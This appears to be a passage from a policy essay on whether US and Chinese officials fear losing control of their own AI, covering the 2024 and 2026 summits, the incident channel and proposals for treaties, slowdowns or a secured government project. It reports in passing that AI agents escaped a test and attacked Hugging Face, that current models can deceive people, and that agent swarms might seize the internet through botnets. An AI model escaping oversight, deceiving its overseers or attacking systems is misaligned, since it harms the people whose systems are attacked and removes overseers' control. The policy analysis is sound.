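The government's largest AI policy is "AI Plus", a plan the State Council published in August 2025 to spread the use of AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Cowhig's examples include AI-assisted policing, medical diagnosis and disaster response, and he says that more than 500 million Chinese people had used AI applications by mid-2026. The CAC, the regulator that publishes warnings about loss of control, also promotes the technology. Its chief engineer, Wu Dong, said in November 2025 that China would continue to give priority to AI development in its plan for 2026 to 2030, according to *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* (Li, 2025).

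TC260's Framework 3.0 likewise calls innovation the first priority and says regulators should leave room for mistakes, but act promptly against risks to national security and human survival. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that Beijing gave development more weight than risk in both words and actions, and that it hoped technical standards would let it avoid choosing between them.

This enthusiasm doesn't prove that Chinese leaders dismiss the danger. If they see AI as a technology like electricity, they may have little interest in racing to superintelligence, and they may be confident partly because they have less powerful systems in mind.

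But AI Plus would make a loss of control more dangerous, because the more a government relies on agents to run power grids, answer emergencies and police cities, the more damage they could do and the harder it would be to switch them all off. CAICT's January 2026 blue book on AI safety compares the programme to a flywheel, in which innovation and use drive each other. It argues that the programme needs a safety core to last, but does not use the comparison to warn that the programme could be hard to stop.

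### Slowdown calls as containment

When Dario Amodei and other American executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, Chinese state media treated the call mainly as a move against China. China Daily, quoted by CNA, called their remarks a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared their proposed cooperation to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The Global Times, a more combative party newspaper, accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook". Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

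The suspicion has some basis. The Business Times reports that Amodei had proposed coordination among companies, the United States and other democracies, a group that leaves out China. The United States also restricts China's access to advanced chips in the name of security. Chen warns that countries ahead in AI may use national security as a reason to control technology and monopolise standards. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, told AFP more mildly that China is concerned that others may use "security" as a tool to restrict its technological development.

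An official can hold that view and still believe in the danger. The Global Times itself argued that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control" in AI development worldwide. The day after he complained of fearmongering, Guo said that countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards" to stop AI from getting out of control, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He added that no country or company could find effective solutions on its own, and he wanted the United Nations to take the leading role. Unlike Trump, who claimed that month that the danger was a hoax, Guo objected to who would decide on a slowdown and who would benefit from it.

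In a trust dilemma, this suspicion matters as much as doubt about the danger. A Chinese leader who feared superintelligence might still refuse to slow down if he expected American companies to continue.

Chinese officials do not seem to have publicly endorsed or rebutted MAIM, but their other statements suggest how they might see it. A government that thinks of AI as electricity would have little reason to risk war over a rival's data centre. Officials who count export controls among the dangers of AI would also be wary of the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* to track advanced chips, although Hendrycks hoped China would cooperate on it. But Chen's ministry is plainly watching American models, as Hendrycks and Khoja would expect of a security service. So far, it has warned about what these models can do to Chinese networks, but not about a superintelligence that would make China's nuclear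 weapons useless.

### Diplomacy or conviction?

A sceptic would say that Chinese officials talk about human control mainly for a foreign audience. China wants influence over international rules, and its leaders look responsible when they speak of safety while Trump promises not to stifle the industry. Xi chose to make his remark at an international conference, which AI Under Heaven, a newsletter by an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, calls a "shopfront" for Chinese products and ideas about governance. TC260 also publishes its frameworks in English, which Chinese engineers would not need.

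Sheehan and Singer considered whether Framework 2.0 was written only for diplomats and mostly rejected that explanation. The CAC released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, although it could have waited a few days for the United Nations General Assembly, where China presented a vaguer plan. TC260 had also begun to turn the first framework into technical standards within four months. Framework 2.0 includes advice on circuit breakers and on testing an agent's tools, which a document written only for diplomats would not need.

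The first standards to take effect, however, were about labelling AI-generated content. Sheehan and Singer say the wish to control politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules. Loss of control may be a sincere worry but not yet a top priority. Tse says China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, which would give the worry more legal force than any framework has.

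Chinese regulators and the experts close to them in effect treat loss of control as a danger to China. They connect it to national security, draw on real incidents and advise Chinese developers on how to prevent it, though they rarely describe a Chinese laboratory making a system that China cannot stop. Xi's position is less certain, because he has said little and his phrases can also refer to political control. Chen treats AI as a danger to the party, but mostly when enemies use it.

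No Chinese leader has proposed a limit on how capable a Chinese AI system may become. China has the power to hold products back, as it did in 2023 when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) made companies delay their chatbots for months while it finished its rules. But those rules came from the regulator's usual concern with content, and they governed services for the public, not the training of more capable models.

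Chinese officials are less likely than American officials to disagree about this in public. Kevin Xu, an investor who follows Chinese technology, told AFP that arguments over AI safety do not play out in public in China as they do in America. There is no Chinese equivalent of Representative Tokuda asking in an open hearing whether her country might lose control of AI. A Chinese official who wanted limits would probably argue for them in private, and one who thought the subject was foreign propaganda would still repeat Xi's phrase.

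Their priorities could change faster than their public language suggests. CAICT ranked loss of control low because it thought it unlikely in the near term. It did not claim that the harm would be small. Ten months later, TC260 warned that AI had begun to improve itself. An official who accepts both judgements no longer has CAICT's reason for putting the problem off.

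## Has a shared fear of losing control shaped US-China talks?

If each government believed that its own AI project endangered it, each would already have its own reason to do what the other asked. The two should then find AI easier to agree on than tariffs or Taiwan. The remaining obstacle in such a trust dilemma is doubt about the rival, so the governments would probably tell each other about their own failures, propose inspections and discuss limits on what developers may build. The talks so far have produced a channel that the two might use to report failures, but no inspections or limits.

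### The 2024 understanding

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Experts from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University had been meeting unofficially since 2019, which helped prepare for the talks, according to *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. An official Chinese summary included the same point, Asia Financial reported in *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

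*U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, published by Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the understanding on nuclear weapons as a signed agreement. According to the White House statement, the two leaders only affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use those weapons. This was probably easy to affirm, since neither leader had an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. They were concerned about a computer error, such as a false alarm that leads to a launch. The understanding would not cover an uncontrolled system that broke into the power grid.

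### From Beijing to Washington

Fear of misuse did more than fear of losing control to revive the talks in 2026. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from public release so that hackers could not exploit it. MacCarthy and Schonander argued that Mythos made a new dialogue urgent, because both countries wanted to keep AI from helping criminals and terrorists carry out cyberattacks or obtain biological and chemical weapons. At their May meeting in Beijing, Trump and Xi agreed to begin talks on AI safety.

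In July, former American officials gave another reason for talks, saying the dialogue would show Washington how far China had got with AI and where it was vulnerable (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This is an argument from American security, but it would appeal equally to an official who wanted to win the race and had no worries about American AI.

By mid-September, Trump's advisers still disagreed about whether to negotiate, and senior officials doubted that anyone could enforce or verify an agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). An American official told the newspaper that the article by China's security minister, Chen Yixin, accurately reflected private worries inside Xi's government. The newspaper interpreted the article as a warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist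 Party rule, although Chen's list was mostly about hostile uses of AI. Unless the official also had secret intelligence, Washington may believe that Beijing fears its own systems more than Chen's article indicates.

Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought a preparatory meeting on AI before Xi's visit to Washington was "entirely unlikely". The two sides did discuss AI a few days later, during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also handle trade, had been setting up a dialogue in which each side could notify the other of AI threats. Either government might therefore have agreed to talk about AI partly to protect the trade truce.

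### Two accounts of one summit

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. In his opening remarks, he said the two countries should keep AI development "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Afterwards, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

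The two governments described the dialogue differently. In the American account, published in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), it is the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the two leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Foreign Ministry, calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", does not mention any such agreement, and lists AI seventh. Both governments promised the next exchange, the Americans by November and the Chinese in November.

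Despite the American name, the dialogue is about AI in general. According to Mint, it covers AI safety, risk management, model testing and human oversight of critical decisions. Officials could discuss loss of control under any of these headings, but they could also avoid it entirely.

As Xi went home, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He also said he did not want to share American technology: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes both remarks. The refusal to share may be the bigger obstacle to mutual restraint, because even if a president decided to slow down, China would have little reason to believe him unless American laboratories let somebody check.

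### What an incident channel could do

The channel is meant to help defuse serious incidents. As the Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out, the governments announced it without giving a starting date or saying which incidents would justify using it or what they would tell each other. It could therefore serve several purposes. Washington might ask Beijing for help against a gang that had used a Chinese AI model to attack American hospitals. It might also warn Beijing that an American company's AI agents had escaped from a test and were attacking Chinese computers, so that Chinese officials did not mistake the attack for sabotage.

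A warning of the second kind would be the clearest sign that fear of losing control had shaped the talks, because a government would be reporting a failure of its own country's AI. But a government can report only the failures it knows about. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had attacked a Chinese company, and Beijing had called before OpenAI discovered the agents' role, an American official might in good faith have denied American involvement.

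An official who did know might hesitate to admit that an American laboratory had lost track of its agents, or to reveal what the agents could do. Both governments may be more comfortable using the channel to complain about each other's AI. Laws requiring companies to report incidents quickly to their own governments would help, and neither government needs the other's agreement to pass one.

### The meeting in Shenzhen

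Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, around the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA. Trump and Xi did issue a declaration with Vladimir Putin that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

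The new understanding is broader than the 2024 one, which covers only nuclear weapons. But both governments wrote down the 2024 understanding, while the new one rests on Bessent's word, and he described its scope in two ways. He first spoke of "any military decisions", which would include a drone's choice of target. Later in the interview, he said that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved, which might let a drone choose its target alone. Neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

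Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an international affairs think tank, supports the idea but told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions people must make. An officer who approved a hundred targets in an hour without examining any would still be "involved". Liao is concerned about AI mistakes that kill people or escalate a war, and a rule against such mistakes would not stop a company from losing control of a superintelligence.

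The Chinese account of the meeting comes closer to addressing loss of control. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The phrase could cover a laboratory's system as well as a weapon, but Xi uses it so often that it reveals little about what he proposed at the meeting.

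Bessent insisted that the understanding did not affect the AI race. He called Chinese models dangerous and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

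Trump went a little further, according to *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article (Frudd, 2026). He said that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Joint rules could restrain American developers as well as Chinese ones, but Trump did not say what the rules would be.

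### Which danger each item addresses

| Item | Written down? | Danger it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Yes, by both governments | A machine's error that starts a nuclear war |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Yes, by both governments | Not specified |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Yes, by both governments | Not specified, but could include misuse and escaped agents |
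| Military crisis memorandum, announced September 2026 | Not finished by early December | Accidents and misunderstandings between armed forces |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | No | Machines' errors in war |

The memorandum has the most established official process behind it. Defence officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a second group met in Shanghai two weeks later to discuss unsafe encounters between the two armed forces, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Even so, disagreements within the American administration have slowed the memorandum. The two countries also have no experience of discussing escaped AI comparable to their experience of discussing collisions at sea.

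On 1 December, Trump and Xi were about to meet for the fourth time in 2026, at the G20 summit in Florida. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that day that the United States wanted "strategic stability" and was not trying to strangle China. This might reassure Chinese officials who see American safety proposals as containment, but Colby was talking about the relationship as a whole. According to news reports from Shenzhen, the leaders discussed AI themselves. The reports do not mention a separate session of the new dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place.

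Nothing in the table limits the computing power developers may use, forbids AI that improves itself without human direction, or lets either side inspect the other's data centres. Connor Leahy of ControlAI told the Los Angeles Times that Washington should put superintelligence on the agenda and push for mutual monitoring to keep either country from pursuing recursively self-improving machines. If both governments feared losing control of their own projects, they would probably be discussing something like his proposal.

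American doubts about verification could also explain these gaps, so they do not prove that the fear is missing. Rivals also tend to start with small agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. But governments held back only by a lack of verification would have good reason to start working on ways to verify an agreement, and Trump says he doesn't want to open anything up.

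### Openings and doubts

Before the Beijing summit, Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* reported that Michael Jinghan Zeng of City University of Hong Kong saw a shared concern that the AI race might lead to an "out of control" scenario. He thought the leaders might at least send a signal that further cooperation could build on. In the same article, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations agreed that the risks would eventually require cooperation, but he doubted that China would make robust commitments on AI safety and keep them. His example of such a risk was a terrorist with a biological weapon, which both governments can fear even if they are confident that they control their own AI.

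Analysts disagree most sharply about whether falling behind makes China more interested in negotiating. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing seems more willing to discuss an agreement as it falls behind. He also said it is watching American incidents such as the Hugging Face attack very closely and worrying more about loss of control. Daniel Remler of CNAS accepts that the Communist Party would not welcome an uncontrollable AI, but he thinks it "would be a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing wants a negotiated solution, particularly from a weak position.

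Both could be right at different stages. A country that is behind has a reason to discuss slowing the leader down whether or not it fears AI, so China's willingness to talk is weak evidence of fear. Such a country has less reason to sign limits that would keep it behind. An offer to restrict Chinese laboratories even if the United States stayed ahead would be much stronger evidence of fear, and China has not made one publicly.

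Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The Atlantic Council's September article *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was right to expect no slowdown from that month's summit, though its title continues "Don't count them out either."

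### Shared dangers, rejected aims

In an October commentary in the Global Times, a Chinese writer who directs an institute for cyberspace governance at Fudan University in Shanghai accepted the danger but still distrusted American proposals. The writer was responding after the American government ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology from their systems and Robert Rubin, a former US treasury secretary, urged the two countries to learn from Cold War arms control.

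The writer takes Rubin's analogy seriously, because the Americans and Soviets were enemies who still had a common interest in preventing human annihilation. The writer also describes the attack on Hugging Face and says such risks do not depend on which country's company made the model. But the commentary accuses Washington of treating China's progress as a threat in itself, and warns that the language of "arms control" could disguise one-sided limits that preserve the American lead. It says China will not give up its right to develop advanced technology.

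The writer proposes that the two countries cooperate on reporting incidents, testing whether AI agents exceed their permissions, emergency communication and human control of critical systems. The testing proposal addresses the risk of a state's own AI disobeying it more directly than anything Trump and Xi have announced. The writer's main objection to arms control is that a cap on computing power could preserve the American lead, because American companies have already trained better models. Testing avoids this problem because both countries could run the same tests while continuing to improve their models. But each side would want to see the other's results, which would reveal some of what the other's best systems can do, and Trump has said he does not want to share that information.

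## Where officials accept the danger, do they slow down?

The Fudan writer's proposal to test AI agents would let both countries keep improving their models. Others who accept that an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger its builder want a treaty against superintelligence, a slowdown across the industry, a guarded government project or a faster race. They can agree on the danger and still want different policies, because the choice also depends on what they believe about engineers, rivals and inspectors. So far, governments that take the danger seriously have mostly asked for better safeguards and kept building.

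### A prohibition by treaty

Supporters of a ban argue that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so no country would benefit from building one. A national ban protects a country only from its own laboratories, so protection from foreign ones requires a treaty. More than 50,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, which describes them as a bipartisan coalition.

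A treaty works best when it limits things other countries can detect. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* gives the example of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where they were hard to detect from a distance. A treaty on superintelligence would probably have to limit chips and data centres because other countries can detect them. Such limits would hold back some harmless projects and might miss a developer who needed little computing power. An official could therefore accept everything ControlAI says about the danger and still refuse to sign, for fear that a rival would cheat.

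### A slowdown that keeps the lead

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Fortune (2026), and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop them. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories want these tools ready for later and do not ask anyone to slow down now. They reason that no company or country can slow things down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

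Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. If that is right, the tools for slowing them down would need to include penalties, but if they are in a trust dilemma, being able to check on one another might be enough. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI seems to hope it would be. He believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer, and he expects voluntary slowdowns to become common (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

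In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI has started to help build its own successors, so it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. Second, the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

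Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks studying them for another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This answers the racers' objection that a delay is useless without advanced systems to study. But researchers will learn even more from the next models, so a company could always use the same reasoning to put off slowing down.

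He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic has committed itself to this.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them. The New Indian Express describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

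Training would continue throughout. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei called a halt infeasible and undesirable. He wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, values its benefits, and believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed that. He also asked for laws, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

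In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, but they do not decide what it should promise. Amodei's later call for legislation answers more of this objection than his first essay did.

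The slowdown also has to preserve the American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei backs tighter limits on chips for China and stronger protection against model theft and copying. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind for the West to lose its dominance by slowing down. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to threaten restrictions that would make a mutual deal more attractive.

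The New Indian Express complains that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It compares his plan to Subversion, the situation in Roussel and colleagues' model in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Under their formulas, if the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 and everything else stays as in the earlier example, the laggard becomes slightly harder to persuade. It pauses only if C, which measures how bad a catastrophe would be, is above about 4.09, instead of 3.56. But its chance of winning by racing while the leader pauses falls from 38 to about 8 per cent, and the leader would now pause even if it thought a catastrophe no worse than defeat.

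Chip controls might therefore make an agreement with China both less necessary and less likely. But the model holds the lead fixed. A real lead shrinks during a pause, and China might respond to the controls by making more of its own chips.

### A secured government project

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) accepts the danger and recommends preparing to build superintelligence. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, which wrote the 2024 report for the State Department. They interviewed more than 100 specialists for the new report. They write that alignment researchers typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at 10 to 80 per cent, and rarely any lower. These figures come from 12 current or former researchers at leading laboratories. Harris and Harris saw no difference between those with and without a financial stake in the companies,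 but a sample of 12 is too small to show one.

They argue for a guarded project on the grounds that espionage has already undermined the American lead. They believe Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, so an American advance may strengthen China before it strengthens the United States. They also argue that security and control are inseparable. A former Israeli cyber operative told them the worst outcome would be an American superweapon with a hidden Chinese or Russian back door, which would seem like a success until someone else took control of it.

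The project they describe would have new data centres and research sites away from cities. Leaders responsible for strategy, security and control would all have to approve any dangerous training run. A full-time expert on control would report directly to the head of the project, and researchers who disagreed with their managers would have legal protection. The government would pay for much of the control research, because companies have little commercial reason to do it. The project would also help to disrupt similar projects abroad. The United States would therefore be using sabotage to win the race, whereas MAIM's proponents hope that the threat of sabotage will prevent a race.

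The argument is weakest where it moves from the danger to the decision to build. Harris and Harris say they are "optimistic that control can be solved well enough" for such a project, mainly because talented people are working on it. Yet they describe the laboratories' best plans for control as a series of hopes that need major breakthroughs, and they concede that nobody could contain a superintelligence with goals of its own for long. Their conclusion depends more on fear of China than on evidence about control. The approval rule could still restrain the project if the person responsible for control were willing to refuse.

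### The more careful side must be first

Clayton and Aschenbrenner expect a lead in AI to make the country safer. Many people who think this way assume that somebody will build superintelligence soon, and conclude that the more careful side should hurry. Treasury Secretary Bessent expressed the fear behind this view when he said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express.

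Suppose a careful builder that hurries has a 25 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, and a careless rival has a 40 per cent chance. Hurrying is safer if the rival is certain to build one unless the careful builder does so first. If the rival has only a 50 per cent chance of building one, holding back is safer because the risk falls to 20 per cent. The example assumes that the winner can stop the rival from building a second system, and it leaves out the danger of foreign domination.

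A laboratory that is more careful than its rival may also not be careful enough. Pachocki's judgement applies to every laboratory, including the ones an American official would call careful. Hurrying also affects the rival's pace. Amodei says Anthropic's "Race to the Top" means setting an example, which works best from the front, and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible.

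In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances.

### Does the language of security favour speed?

Some critics think calling AI a security matter pushes governments towards haste, secrecy and exemptions, whatever the speaker intended. Exemptions are common. For instance, the European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

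Abiri grants that national security is what counts and then examines three promises made by those who would give up safety rules to win the race:

- Deregulation is supposed to produce a lasting lead, but AI capabilities spread to rivals within months.
- It is supposed to speed up innovation, but clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty. Abiri credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD.
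- It is supposed to make the country safer, but it helps propagandists now, could help people make biological weapons later, and in the long run encourages states to deploy AGI they cannot control.

The comparison with cars does not support a ban, which would stop a product instead of improving it. The rapid spread of AI also weakens the case for national rules, since one country's rules cannot keep a dangerous capability from appearing elsewhere. But Abiri argues for stronger rules on national security grounds, which shows that security language can be used to argue for restraint.

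Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West distrust such language more. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they contrast today's AI industry with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found the analysis of technological risk. Starr thought engineers should estimate a risk and society should decide whether to accept it. He proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people. He worked during an arms race but did not use it as a reason to drop the limit.

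According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies and safety organisations now set the limits themselves and loosen the meaning of established terms such as "safety case", a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Armed forces may then adopt unreliable systems that an adversary can exploit, which would weaken the United States.

Khlaaf and Myers West would probably count the own-security argument as part of the problem, since it relies on the kind of speculation about existential risk that they reject. Yet applying Starr's limit to existential risk would set a very strict standard. Hubinger says the risk of extinction within a decade exceeds 10 per cent. Even 10 per cent is about 1 per cent a year, or 10,000 expected deaths per million people, which is 100 times what Starr would have allowed.

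Another criticism, from the study of international relations, is that making one nation feel secure can make the world more dangerous. A lead large enough to reassure Washington may frighten Beijing into taking risks. On this view, officials and experts choose to present an issue as a security threat, so they can also choose how much of it to include. A government could treat self-improving AI, or AI in command of weapons, as a security matter without treating every improvement in chatbots as one. If it treats all progress in AI that way, rivals will respond to all of it, which may start the race the government feared.

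### Two replies

Advocates of restraint can reply that the own-security argument doesn't involve a foreign enemy. Speed is useful against another state, but if the danger is a machine in the country's own data centres, building it faster makes matters worse. This logic is good, but officials may bring a foreign enemy into the argument anyway. Weinberger used nuclear winter to argue for more accurate warheads, and British ministers answered questions about superintelligence with investment figures.

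Accepting the argument does not prevent secrecy either. Harris and Harris consider a close race with China in which the United States does not trust its own methods of control. They name something that would be among the best things to have in that situation, but the public version of their report redacts it. It could be a way to stop, to sabotage China or to continue. There may be good reasons to hide it from China, but the redaction also keeps Americans from judging the plan for the situation in which restraint would matter most.

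The other reply is that security agencies will take charge anyway. Harris and Harris expect the government to realise suddenly that it needs a national project, and Hendrycks and Khoja think spying on rivals' technology is part of these agencies' normal work. If so, advocates cannot keep the agencies away from AI by avoiding the word "security". That is a reason to make sure the agencies understand loss of control, but not to involve them sooner.

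Security powers have already slowed American companies. By July 2026, Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of another after officials found similar capabilities in it. Congress had passed no law that could work so quickly. But the restrictions limited who could use the models, so the companies could keep training better ones.

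### Which beliefs decide

People who agree about the danger can disagree about each of the following:

| Conclusion | Can engineers solve control in time? | Will rivals stop? | Can anyone verify a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prohibition by treaty** | Nobody can count on it | Yes, if others do | Well enough to catch large projects |
| **Slowdown that keeps the lead** | Probably, with more time | Not without pressure | In part, with evaluators inside companies |
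| **Secured government project** | Well enough | Probably not | Not yet |
| **Faster work** | Yes, if the careful side leads | No | No |

An official's belief about whether anyone can control a superintelligence matters most when the official is certain. Officials who are sure that nobody can control one have no reason to build it, even if China is building one, because a second uncontrolled system would not protect anyone from the first, while officials who are sure that American engineers will control it have little reason to slow down for safety. Most officials are probably unsure, and their choice depends on what they expect rivals to do and whether they could verify it.

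A limit on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest to verify. Amodei models a speed limit on SALT, the Soviet-American talks that capped missiles, but The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles but cannot show what a data centre is training. Evaluators inside the data centre could find out, if both governments admitted them. Harris and Harris want their project to develop chips that could verify an agreement without either side having to trust the other. They say this technology does not exist and would normally take years to develop.

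### Signs of restraint or acceleration

The clearest sign of restraint would be a government that stopped a training run at home because it feared losing control, while a rival carried on. A published limit on AI self-improvement, with a regulator able to enforce it, would also count. More money for control research would be ambiguous evidence, because it could support either a pause or a faster project.

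The argument that uncontrolled superintelligence threatens the state that builds it would be accelerating AI if officials cited loss of control as a reason to shorten safety reviews, exempt a project from ordinary law or classify its test results. Their reasons would matter as much as their actions, since a government might have done the same out of fear of China alone. Comparing agencies that heard the argument with similar agencies that did not would help to separate its effect from the effect of that fear.

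In a secret project, outsiders wouldn't see the approvals or the refusals. The government could still publish how many training runs its control expert had opposed and how many of those went ahead, and a foreign spy would learn very little from those numbers.
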